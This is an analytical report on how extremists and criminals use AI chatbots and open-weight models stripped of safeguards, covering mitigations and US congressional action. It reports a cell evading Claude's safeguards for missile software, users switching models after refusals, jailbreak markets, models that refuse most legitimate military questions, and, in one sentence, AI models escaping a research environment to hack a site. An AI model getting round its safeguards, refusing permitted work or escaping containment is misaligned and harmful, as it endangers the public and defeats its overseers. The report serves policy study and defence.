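Juelich's interviewees credited AI with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. One former fighter told her, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). If they are right, AI would be supplying some of the tacit knowledge that armed groups otherwise gain by practice. But a fighter who trusts AI that much may also act on a wrong answer.

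The study did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that AI had made otherwise impossible attacks possible. The evidence is testimony from former members, with no chat records to check it against. Because access was so restricted, some of them may have been repeating what commanders told them. But Juelich interviewed people more than once on average, which would have made it harder to keep up an invented story, and members of rival factions described similar arrangements. Her findings are good evidence that the organisation used AI systematically, and weaker evidence that it fought better as a result.

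The Cambridge research also changed the debate about how fast terrorists are adopting AI. Wells had called their use "largely ad hoc and experimental". By August 2026, *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) was citing the research to argue that AI was already part of terrorist recruitment and planning. Neither position assumes that terrorists use models without safeguards. A group with laptops, money, outside trainers and a reason to fear surveillance still used ordinary chatbots, and apparently found them good enough.

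Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company found a cell in northern Yemen using Claude, the company's own model, to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The cell had three weapons programs, including one for a ballistic missile meant to travel more than 2,000 kilometres. Its members used Claude in place of human software engineers and ran several copies at once, with one writing code and another reviewing it.

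Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but not all, and the cell concealed the purpose of its work. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, but the test apparently failed, because within hours its members asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that they had put a working weapon into use.

The company did not say which organisation the cell belonged to. The Houthi movement, which MEMRI includes among designated terrorist groups, controls much of northern Yemen, so a connection is plausible but unproven. The work was also very different from the requests members of Congress typed in April. The cell already had expertise and hardware, including a rocket to test, that a novice with the same access to Claude would have lacked. Claude did work that would otherwise have required programmers.

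Anthropic banned every account it could link to the cell and shared what it had learned with government and industry partners. But by then the cell had built a simulation toolkit that ran offline, without Claude.

### Evidence about models without safeguards

The clearest public sign of an extremist using a model without safeguards is a message that the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, found in a pro-ISIS chat room. The poster claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing of Trump Tower, according to NPR. The claim may be true, or the poster may have been trying to impress other members. NPR presented the message as anecdotal evidence and reported no arrest or plot connected with it.

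The committee credited its statement about extremists to NCITE, whose 2025 report on malign uses of AI covered models without constraints. But malign uses include more than extremist ones, and when NCITE (2025) introduced the report on its podcast, it named no extremist who had used such a model. The center may know of cases that it cannot publish.

Tech Against Terrorism wrote in its press release that terrorist groups "can" take open models, remove their safety features and run them offline. This is possible, but readers could easily mistake it for a description of what groups are doing, particularly because the organization also reports more than 30 real cases in the same document.

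The evidence about criminals is much stronger. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face and looked for services built on them. Of the 188 AI web applications they examined, 52 used such models. They also found 229 open-source applications on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums.

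Lin and colleagues' total is larger than Sokhansanj's count of 8,608 partly because their broader definition includes models that never had safeguards. The most downloaded model, with more than 19 million downloads, was one that its developer had released without moderation. Lin and colleagues started with a small group of models they already knew to be uncensored and used software to trace related models and training data. They tested a random sample of 84 of the models they identified, and all 84 were uncensored.

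The services offered sexual role-play and storytelling, unrestricted chat, help with hacking, and malicious code. Some produced sexual material involving children. One application reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. Experienced users on the forums helped newcomers set up cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots.

Criminals therefore do use models without safeguards, and some of them make money from it. But Lin and colleagues studied only the activities that these services advertised, which did not include planning terrorist attacks. The behavior of a sexual role-play service's customers is also poor evidence of what a bomber would do. The more relevant finding is that people without much skill could get help from others on the same forum, which an extremist could do too.

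According to Wells, organised criminals had adopted AI faster than terrorists, and the market for cybercrime services already included "dark" language models without safeguards. He suggested that criminals are more pragmatic and have fewer ideological objections to new technology. Criminals also have an obvious use for a model that can write large numbers of fraudulent messages, whereas someone planning one attack may need only a few answers and can try to get them from the chatbot already on their phone.

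Anthropic's report gives a few examples of what determined users do when a closed model refuses their requests. One platform gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, and used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days. Anthropic said it was not accusing the scientists themselves of intending harm. In another case, a user had Claude help build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the user's account did not affect it.

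These users were researchers and people working for a state, and Anthropic did not say that any of the other models had had their safeguards removed. Their behavior still supports one part of the committee's concern, which is that refusals and bans from one company can push a persistent user to other models, some of which run where no company can intervene.

### Why most known cases involve chatbots

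Using a closed model leaves records with its provider, and those records can reach investigators, courts and the public. Finnish court records showed how long the Pirkkala attacker had used ChatGPT. Anthropic could study the techniques used through 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 because the activity took place on its own service. Nobody can compile a similar record of misuse for models that people run on private computers.

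Legal incentives add to this difference. A victim or a state can sue the company behind a chatbot, and the lawsuit brings the conversations to public attention. Uthmeier also wants new criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). If the Florida State University suspect had used a stripped model, the case might have attracted far less attention, because the obvious defendants would have been the developer of the original model, who had built in refusals, and an anonymous volunteer who had removed them.

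Court cases are also out of date by the time they appear. Hadley calls arrests and prosecutions "a lagging indicator", because they reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only people who have been charged. Many of the best-known attacks took place in the first half of 2025, while the number of abliterated models was still growing quickly. If extremists began using them widely in 2026, few of those cases would have reached court yet.

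The methods police and intelligence agencies use to find extremists before an attack mostly depend on the extremists communicating with someone. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) lists intercepted communications, social media monitoring, assessments of threatening behavior and reports from human sources. A conversation with a model running on a private computer produces no message to intercept and no post to read. The person who made the claim about Trump Tower was discovered because they told other people in a chat room.

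For these reasons, the public record probably understates the use of stripped models, but the hidden use may still be small. ChatGPT is free, familiar and already on the phones of many people who later become attackers, so it would probably appear in most cases even if every kind of use were equally visible. The former Boko Haram members also named only mainstream chatbots, and that evidence came from interviews, which don't depend on company records.

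Private use can also leave evidence, because police commonly seize an attacker's computer and could find a downloaded model on it. If the attackers caught in 2025 had often used stripped models, investigators should have found some of those models. The lack of reports of such finds is modest evidence that this use was uncommon among attackers who were caught. The evidence would be stronger if police routinely looked for these models and named them in public, but in the New York case the public knows only that the suspect "used AI".

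The same reasoning is of little use for studying people who prepare an attack and then give up, or who remain undetected. For them, the best available evidence may be what extremists tell one another. A monthly count of posts in known extremist channels that recommend or ask about stripped models would test the committee's word "increasingly" without access to anyone's computer.

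## What could reduce the risk from models without safeguards?

Nobody can supervise a model without safeguards on a private computer, so measures to reduce the risk have to work before someone downloads the model or after they have used it. Before the download, developers decide what a model learns, how to test it and whether to publish its weights. Other companies host the files or rent out the machines that run the largest models. After using a model, anyone planning an attack still has to get materials and avoid attention.

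Developers of open-weight models have written little about what they do before release. Casper and colleagues checked the technical documents for the most downloaded 2025 model from each of ten leading developers.

| Measure | Developers that mentioned it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Keeping harmful material out of the training data | 6 |
| Training meant to make safeguards hard to remove | 0 |
| Tests of the model after deliberate tampering | 1 |
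| Release in stages | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies and altered versions | 0 |

A developer may have taken one of these steps without mentioning it. But some of the six described safety training at a later stage, so fewer than six may have filtered the original data.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals can't expose knowledge that the model never acquired, so developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data.

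The clearest successes are in biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered material related to biological threats out of the text used to train language models, then tried to restore the knowledge with further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, covering 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and did better than the comparison models against every kind of attack but one. Further training on ordinary, unrelated text weakened two other kinds of safeguard but did not restore the missing knowledge.

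Filtering can also require little computing. Casper and colleagues describe one method that needed less than 1 percent of the computing used for training, although it threw out many harmless documents. But they also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and suspect that a lot depends on how a developer does it. Filtering seems to work best when developers leave out a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as toxic language. It is unclear whether it could work for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

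Filtering is therefore poorly suited to most of the questions members of Congress described after the April briefing. A plan to kidnap a lawmaker or attack a school relies on maps, schedules and common knowledge about weapons, and no developer could remove all of that and still have a useful model. Filtering is more promising for explosives, because the knowledge is more specialised, but that knowledge overlaps with ordinary chemistry.

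A user can also give a model the knowledge it lacks. Casper and colleagues report that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or scientific paper. The user would have to find the right document, which is harder for a beginner than for an expert, though a model that can search the web might find it for them. Human experts search their own fields better than outsiders do, so a model trained without a subject may also search it badly. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

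Filtering makes a model less useful to legitimate users, such as virologists who want a research assistant. Developers could partly make up for this by offering vetted scientists a less filtered model through a closed service, though the scientists would then lose the privacy and control that attract many people to open weights.

Some researchers have proposed teaching models false information about hazardous procedures, so that an attacker would get a confident but wrong answer. However, the false information can also affect answers on related subjects, and a student asking an innocent question could get the same wrong answer as the attacker.

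### Making refusals harder to remove

Developers can also train a model so that its refusals are harder to remove. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have repeatedly undone such training without much effort, and the models that resisted longer tended to lose general knowledge and fluency.

Even if researchers solve this problem, some people will have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. In a March 2026 study, researchers tested 31 public models and three military ones on legitimate military questions developed by veterans of the US Army and special forces. One model refused 98.2 percent of the questions outright. Safety training had taught these models to avoid violence, terrorism and military technology, which soldiers have to ask about. When the researchers removed the refusals from a model adapted for military use, the share of questions it answered rose by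 66.5 percentage points, while its performance on other military tasks fell by about 2 percent.

That is a strong case against needless refusals but a weaker one for keeping refusals easy to remove. The researchers themselves recommended closed military models, trained more deeply so that they would not refuse. An army can afford to commission one. A small security company probably can't, so it would lose more if the refusals in public models became permanent.

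### Testing what remains after removal

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can remove the safeguards, measure what the altered model can do and publish the results. Otherwise, a safety test may mostly measure refusals that users can remove.

The omission matters more for larger models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a set of software for such tests, compares models with and without their safeguards on dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking. It covers models from two families, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. The difference between the intact and altered versions grew with model size, so a reassuring result for a small model is weak evidence about a large one from the same family.

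OpenAI published a test of this kind for its open-weight model gpt-oss, although Adam Hadley wrote in July 2026 that he was not aware of any major open-weight release with one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at creating biological threats and at hacking. The altered model still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. The test was in one respect harder than what Hadley asked for, because OpenAI tried to add dangerous abilities as well as expose existing ones. But it covered only biology and cybersecurity, so it couldn't show whether an altered gpt-oss would help someone build a bomb or plan a shooting. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

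The large American releases since July show little sign of change. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the company gave the model additional safety training because of the risks of open weights, and that the results showed "strong safeguards". It does not report whether those safeguards survive an attempt to remove them, though it refers readers to a separate model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report. Amazon (2026) introduced its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December with a table of 12 benchmarks, all measuring how well models do coding, scientific or office work.

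Governments have tested open-weight models too. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a preliminary review of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before the company released the weights. While Moonshot AI was running the model as a service, they tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop ways to exploit software flaws.

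The institutes tested the model with its safety training intact and its provider still in control. Removing those safeguards may make little difference for hacking, since a model that already attempts such work has few refusals to remove. It could make a large difference for explosives or attack planning, but a review of cyber capabilities cannot show how an altered Kimi K3 would respond to such requests.

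A good test result also applies only to the risks the developer chose to test. Meta evaluated Muse Spark Open under a framework that covers "the most severe risks". Heath found that none of the main risk frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind has a separate category for terrorism, although OpenAI's mentions terrorists as possible users of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A model could pass every test for catastrophic weapons and still help with an attack that kills ten people.

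People who oppose restrictions have less reason to object to these tests than to any other measure, because publishing a result takes nothing away from users. Deciding how to respond to a bad result is harder. Hadley thinks that if a model is highly capable and its safeguards are easy to remove, the proportionate response may be a controlled release or no release.

### Holding a model back

According to CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe*, developers decide whether to publish a model's weights solely on their own judgment, with no shared standards. European law is a partial exception. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its requirements, but that the exemption does not cover frontier models. Heath adds that the EU's AI Office can demand access to a model and impose large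 fines, but that the code of practice under the Act does not list terrorist use as a separate risk.

Casper and colleagues suggest that developers first give a small group access, watch for unexpected uses and adjust the safeguards before anyone can download the weights. This limited release should reveal honest mistakes and surprising abilities. It is less likely to reveal what a terrorist would do, because a terrorist can wait for the full release. Developers can also use technical methods to keep control for longer, such as leaving part of the model on their servers. These methods make the model slower and remove much of the privacy and independence that users of open weights want.

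Companies sometimes keep a model closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta wants its more advanced Muse Wonder to remain proprietary and has cited security and performance. A company also has a commercial reason to keep its best product closed, so outsiders can't tell how much the security concern counted.

The best-known recent case against too much restriction is *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power would be safe, and proposes a "balance of power as the foundation of safety", with capable AI in many people's hands. The essay appeared in August, two months before Meta published Muse Spark Open's weights, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta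 releases latest model* (2026).

A balance of power can protect people in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same models as attackers, but it does much less to protect them from a bomb. Being able to download the model that the attacker used does not make people at a public celebration any safer. Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed also suggests that the company does not think every model should be published.

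The concern about power is still serious. The developer of a tool for removing refusals told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and warned that power structures would become permanent if only the powerful had unrestricted models. Companies make these decisions with little public say, and they sometimes refuse reasonable requests. An independent body could set the limits instead, which would address the objection about who decides but not the objection to having limits at all.

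A rule in one country would also not cover models released elsewhere. In October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Muse Spark Open and another new American model, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. An American rule could still have mattered, because many of the models people strip of safeguards are versions of Meta's Llama. But if American companies stopped publishing weights, volunteers could switch to Chinese models, as some already have.

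### Hosting sites and rented computers

Tech Against Terrorism, which does not want a ban on open models, argued in its July press release for action on how companies evaluate and distribute them. It also asked governments to track the circulation of models whose safeguards have been removed as a major national security concern.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can limit access to models trained specifically for "harmful purposes", NPR reported, citing Bengio and colleagues. That rule is a poor fit for models with their safeguards removed, because the person who made one may have wanted it to answer every request, with no particular harm in mind. Thousands of these models were on Hugging Face when NPR published its report.

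A hosting site could easily find many models without safeguards today because uploaders label them. Sokhansanj used these labels to count the models. If the site began deleting labelled models, uploaders would probably stop labelling them, and the site would have to test each model or trace where it came from. Casper and colleagues report that hosting sites already struggle to identify models that break their rules. Tracing the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons, and the hidden marks that developers can put in a model often become undetectable after ordinary changes to it.

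Imperfect enforcement could still make models without safeguards harder to find. Twenty accounts supplied most of the downloads that Sokhansanj counted, so removing their models would hinder someone acting on impulse. A determined person would look elsewhere, and the tool developer who spoke to NPR is already working to keep the tool available if hosting sites take down altered models.

Removing models without safeguards would also affect people who use them for good reasons. Noam Schwartz told NPR that they can help catch bad actors and support cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter said police might use one to simulate possible attacks. NCITE needed such models for its own demonstrations to Congress.

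A site could ask these users to identify themselves and explain their purpose, instead of deleting the models. This is a reasonable compromise for police and universities, but less so for an independent researcher with no institution to vouch for them. It would also fail as soon as one approved user passed a copy to someone else.

Companies that run models for customers could also intervene, and Hadley argues that they are well placed to check on customers who use stripped models at scale. A company could ask who the customer is, add its own filters or refuse to run a model it knows is stripped. These measures would matter most for the largest models, which few people can run at home. There is little public evidence about how many companies take such measures or how well they work. A customer who rents a bare machine and installs the model privately would also be harder to check unless the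 company inspected what its customers ran, and law firms and hospitals would have good reason to object to such inspections.

Rented computing is also becoming less necessary. Meta says two high-end Apple desktop computers can run Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights. Few people will buy such machines to plan a crime, but an organised group could, and no hosting company would see how the group used them.

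None of these measures affects the copies that people have already downloaded, and owners can make those copies more useful by connecting them to new documents and search tools. Acting now would help mainly by limiting access to future models, which are likely to be more capable.

### Materials, tips and investigation

Someone who gets an attack plan from a model still has to carry it out, which gives other people a chance to stop them. Governments restrict or monitor sales of some explosive precursors, the chemicals used to make homemade explosives. These controls can work whether the buyer learned about a chemical from a model without safeguards, a mainstream chatbot or an old manual. They also give shop staff a reason to report a suspicious purchase.

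GAO's investigators found some of the materials that chatbots had suggested. If a beginner can buy what a plan requires, the seller may be the last person who could notice the plan before the device is built. But sales controls can cover only some materials, because many have ordinary uses and restricting them would inconvenience honest buyers. Such controls also wouldn't prevent attacks with a knife or a car.

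Tips from the public can also help prevent those simpler attacks. A model without safeguards will not report its user, but a relative, classmate or colleague may notice threats, a sudden interest in past attackers or unexplained preparations. Tips are less likely when a person confides in nobody, which could become more common if chatbots replace human company.

Investigators also need to know how attackers are using AI. Heath, who advises OpenAI and Anthropic as a tester and runs an AI safety company, proposes that AI companies, online platforms and governments pool information about terrorist misuse of AI, check it and send the results back to those who can act on them. Technology companies already share digital fingerprints of known terrorist images and videos through an industry group, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Heath wants to add patterns of AI misuse to that kind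 of exchange.

The information would come mostly from services that can see what their users do, so it would cover closed models better than models with their safeguards removed. Police could fill part of the gap by recording which models they find on seized computers and sharing the results. Investigators who knew which model a suspect had used could test what advice it would have produced, and look for the purchases and journeys that following the advice would have required.

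## What did Congress do before and after the briefing?

Congress has passed no law on AI models with their safeguards removed, before or since the April briefing. Members proposed many AI bills in 2026, and the House Homeland Security Committee held hearings and ran a seven-month investigation, but most of this work concerns Chinese companies or the largest AI developers. Members who attended the briefing said it made regulation feel more urgent. The public record does not show that it led to any particular measure.

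### A bill older than the briefing

The bill closest to the subject of the briefing was the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, which August Pfluger, chair of the committee's counterterrorism subcommittee, introduced in February 2025, more than a year before the briefing. Gabe Evans co-sponsored it. The House passed it that November by a unanimous voice vote, as Swindle reported. Pfluger and Evans were among the members who reacted most strongly to the briefing in April.

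The version of U.S. Congress' *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) that the House passed would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to send Congress a threat assessment within a year, and then every year for the next five years. Each assessment would analyse the previous year's incidents and recommend countermeasures. The department would publish the unclassified part and brief Congress within 30 days. The intelligence agencies and the FBI would have to share what they know with the department. The bill places no duty on AI developers, hosting sites or users.

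The required analysis is also narrower than the April session. It covers the use of AI to spread extremist messages and recruit people, and to develop or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The secretary could choose to include planning a kidnapping, a shooting or an ordinary bombing, but the bill doesn't list these, although they were the attacks members mostly described after the briefing. The bill also doesn't require a record of what kind of model an attacker used. Recording this would take little work and could show whether extremists are turning to stripped models, as the committee says they are.

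The Senate received the bill on 20 November 2025 and sent it to its homeland security committee, where LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB1736* (2025), lists it as pending. Rick Scott of Florida introduced a Senate version with Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming on 11 June 2026, seven weeks after the briefing. LegiScan's *US SB4762* (2026) shows it in the same committee.

Office of Sen. Rick Scott's *Sen. Rick Scott Introduces Legislation to Track Terrorist Organizations* (2026) carries statements on the Senate version from Scott, Lummis and Pfluger, but none of them mentioned the demonstration at the briefing. Pfluger, who had called it "really scary", wrote instead about his missions as a fighter pilot and about terrorists using AI to recruit and train. This omission is some evidence that the briefing did not prompt the Senate version. The briefing may still have encouraged them, but they already had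 a reason to act, because the House had passed its bill and the Senate had left it in committee for more than six months.

If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, both versions will lapse and supporters will have to introduce the bill again.

### The push to override state laws

The White House had been asking Congress to limit state regulation of AI. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, a December 2025 executive order said that differing state laws could slow innovation, and told officials to draft recommendations for a single federal policy. eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy* describes the resulting four-page framework, released in March, which asked Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Politico's article on the briefing, as reprinted by the House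 Homeland Security Committee, noted that President Trump was still pressing for this in April, with a proposal that also included protections for underage users.

A federal law overriding state laws would not itself regulate any model. It would affect stripped models only if it cancelled rules on publishing or hosting model weights that a state had adopted or was about to adopt. Overriding state laws had some bipartisan support in early summer. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

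### The investigation into Chinese models

On 29 April, a week after the briefing, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, announced a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI models. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) quotes letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

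In the Anysphere letter, the chairmen warned that models without "equivalent safeguards" may reach "hostile state actors, terrorist organizations, and criminal enterprises." They were describing distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company that distils an American model can copy much of its ability without copying its refusals or the filters around it. The warning resembles the subject of the briefing, but distillation leaves the original model unchanged.

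Measures against distillation might slow some Chinese developers, but they would not affect models made by removing the safeguards from weights published by American companies such as Meta.

The April announcement ended with a list of the committee's earlier hearings and letters on related subjects, but it left out the demonstration the committee had hosted seven days before. The committee did mention the demonstration in July, when the chairmen sent a similar letter to the delivery company DoorDash. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) includes it in the last paragraph of the background, after a demonstration by Anthropic, a war game and a hearing. This is the closest official link between the briefing and the investigation, but it shows only that the committee regards both as part of its work on AI.

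The chairmen published their findings on 20 November in a report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee. The report argues that American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading American systems. It warns that a company can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products, so that later users don't know where it came from.

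The report also acknowledges the problem NCITE demonstrated. The chairmen write of the newest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, that "safeguards can be stripped away for a few thousand dollars in compute." They use this as an argument against Chinese models, although users can also strip the safeguards from American open-weight models. Their main concern is hacking rather than terrorism. They cite breaches at several South Korean financial institutions as an early warning. The attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

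According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report makes 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, testing those models systematically, and listing the AI components in a product. These measures would affect organisations that use AI openly and, unlike someone planning an attack at home, have contracts or regulators to answer to.

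Another recommendation, an American open-weight initiative, could slightly increase the supply of stripped models, because volunteers would have more good models to alter. The added risk may be small, since capable Chinese models would remain available. But the government could require the developers it supports to test what their models can do with the safeguards removed. The chairmen group their recommendations under five headings, none of which refers to this problem.

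### Company briefings, an executive order and a hearing

The committee also heard about closed models in the same weeks. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic gave committee staff separate classified briefings on their new cyber models the day after NCITE's session. In May, Anthropic executives showed members how Claude Mythos finds flaws in software. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) says that members also discussed competition with China, safeguards for advanced models and the effects on local governments and water systems.

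On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Andy Ogles summarised it two days later at a hearing of his cybersecurity subcommittee (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). He said three departments were to develop a classified way to measure AI models' cyber capabilities and design a voluntary scheme giving the government early access to the most advanced models.

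Early access could help officials learn what an open-weight model can do before anyone downloads it, but a voluntary scheme does not let them stop its release. The government has more power over closed models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to a Mythos model that same month.

Ogles's hearing on 4 June was the committee's best public opportunity to follow up on the briefing. In his opening statement, he mentioned the China investigation and roundtables, hearings and briefings with AI laboratories and cybersecurity companies, but not NCITE's session. He warned that a foreign adversary could copy an American model, remove its safeguards and release it "with the safety switches turned off". Like the Anysphere letter, his warning presents the removal of safeguards as something foreign rivals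 do to American models. At the briefing, members had also tried American models that were already available to download.

He then asked about jailbreaking. Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, described an underground marketplace that advertises jailbreaks and bots for as little as $99 a month, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026). Closing that market would not remove the models with their safeguards removed that are available on ordinary public websites.

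Jack Cable, who runs the software security company Corridor, told Ogles that companies choose Chinese open-weight models because the models perform best, and argued for American ones "that have safeguards in place". The committee's summary of the hearing includes no exchange on whether those safeguards could be removed.

Chris Meserole, of the industry-funded Frontier Model Forum, testified that foreign developers once took 12 to 18 months to match a new American model and now take about four to six. If a closed American model gained a dangerous ability, Congress would therefore have only a few months to act before a model that anyone can download had it too.

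### The kill switch bill and its rivals

In July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow an AI model (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). Grounds for an order would include a model hiding its abilities or evading a shutdown order, and conduct that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. Companies would have to build the means to comply, and could be fined up to $20 million a day for violations.

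The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models that took at least $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The volunteers who strip safeguards from models are far below both thresholds. A large company that publishes weights could be above them, but it can switch off only the copies on its own servers. If the law required a working switch for every copy, the company could not legally publish the weights. The law would not apply to downloaded copies if it required a switch only for the company's own service. For open-weight models, which reading applied would matter more than the size of the fine.

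The same day, Obernolte and Scott Franklin of Florida proposed the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the original co-sponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require independent audits, risk-management plans and reports of serious incidents, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would also set national standards to keep rules from differing between states.

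Neither bill moved quickly. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. In the Senate that week, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

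By early December the proposals had become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a retreat from what the White House had asked for in March.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, goes furthest on release by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding safety standards. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators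 inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

### Which models the measures would reach

The table shows whether each measure would affect a stripped model already on a private computer, the release of the next open-weight model, or closed services. The first row is based on the text of the bill, and the others on published descriptions.

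| Measure | Stage | Stripped model on a private computer | Next open-weight release | Closed services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act | Passed the House, in Senate committee | No | No | No |
| Executive order of 2 June | Signed | No | Only if the developer volunteers | Yes, voluntarily |
| Recommendations on Chinese models | Published 20 November | No, outside restricted workplaces | Would encourage American releases and limit some uses of Chinese ones | Little |
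| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed in July | No | Perhaps, for the largest companies | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed | No | Perhaps, if regulators could block publication | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | No | Yes, if publishing weights counts as release | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | No | Perhaps, through blocking powers or liability | Yes |

Once the kind of model that members used in April is on someone's computer, no measure in the table would affect it. Pfluger's bill would at least lead to a count of some of the harm, if investigators found out about it.

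The three December proposals could do more about future models, because a regulator can block a model only before people download it. Much would depend on their definitions and thresholds. A licensing law that counted publishing a model as a release would let the regulator ask what the model can do after someone removes its refusals. A law limited to the most advanced models might never cover the small ones that people run at home.

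Liability raises a similar problem. A court would have to decide whether a developer is responsible for a model that a stranger altered after publication. Companies might stop publishing capable models if they were liable, but if they were exempt, the rule would do little about stripped models, because the person who altered the file is often anonymous and may be unable to pay damages.

### Whether the briefing influenced any of this

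The strongest evidence that the briefing had an effect is what members said in the following days. Axios reported that the session gave committee members "new urgency on regulating AI". Pfluger said Congress and the executive branch needed to work with industry so that models have guardrails and children are safe. Ogles said that "Congress is light years behind" the technology. These remarks show that the demonstration made an impression, but they do not commit anyone to a particular bill.

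Most of the later measures have documented explanations other than the briefing. Lieu said his bill was urgently needed because of new cybersecurity risks, and pointed to OpenAI's disclosure that week that two of its models had escaped a research environment and hacked into Hugging Face. The April letters in the China investigation cited a White House memo on distillation. The foreword to the November report lists its sources as including company documents, classified briefings and closed-door roundtables, some with academic researchers, but does not mention the demonstration.

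Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, told reporters that one of her first hearings would cover AI risks and ways to improve safety. "We need to act now," she said. She was responding to GAO's finding that four mainstream chatbots had produced attack plans. Mascaro reports that GAO began the audit behind that finding in December 2025, four months before NCITE's briefing on Capitol Hill, so the briefing cannot have prompted it.

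Both versions of Pfluger's bill have also been pending in her committee. A hearing based on GAO's audit would naturally focus on closed chatbots. Senators could widen it by asking witnesses what happens when the same request goes to a model with no provider.

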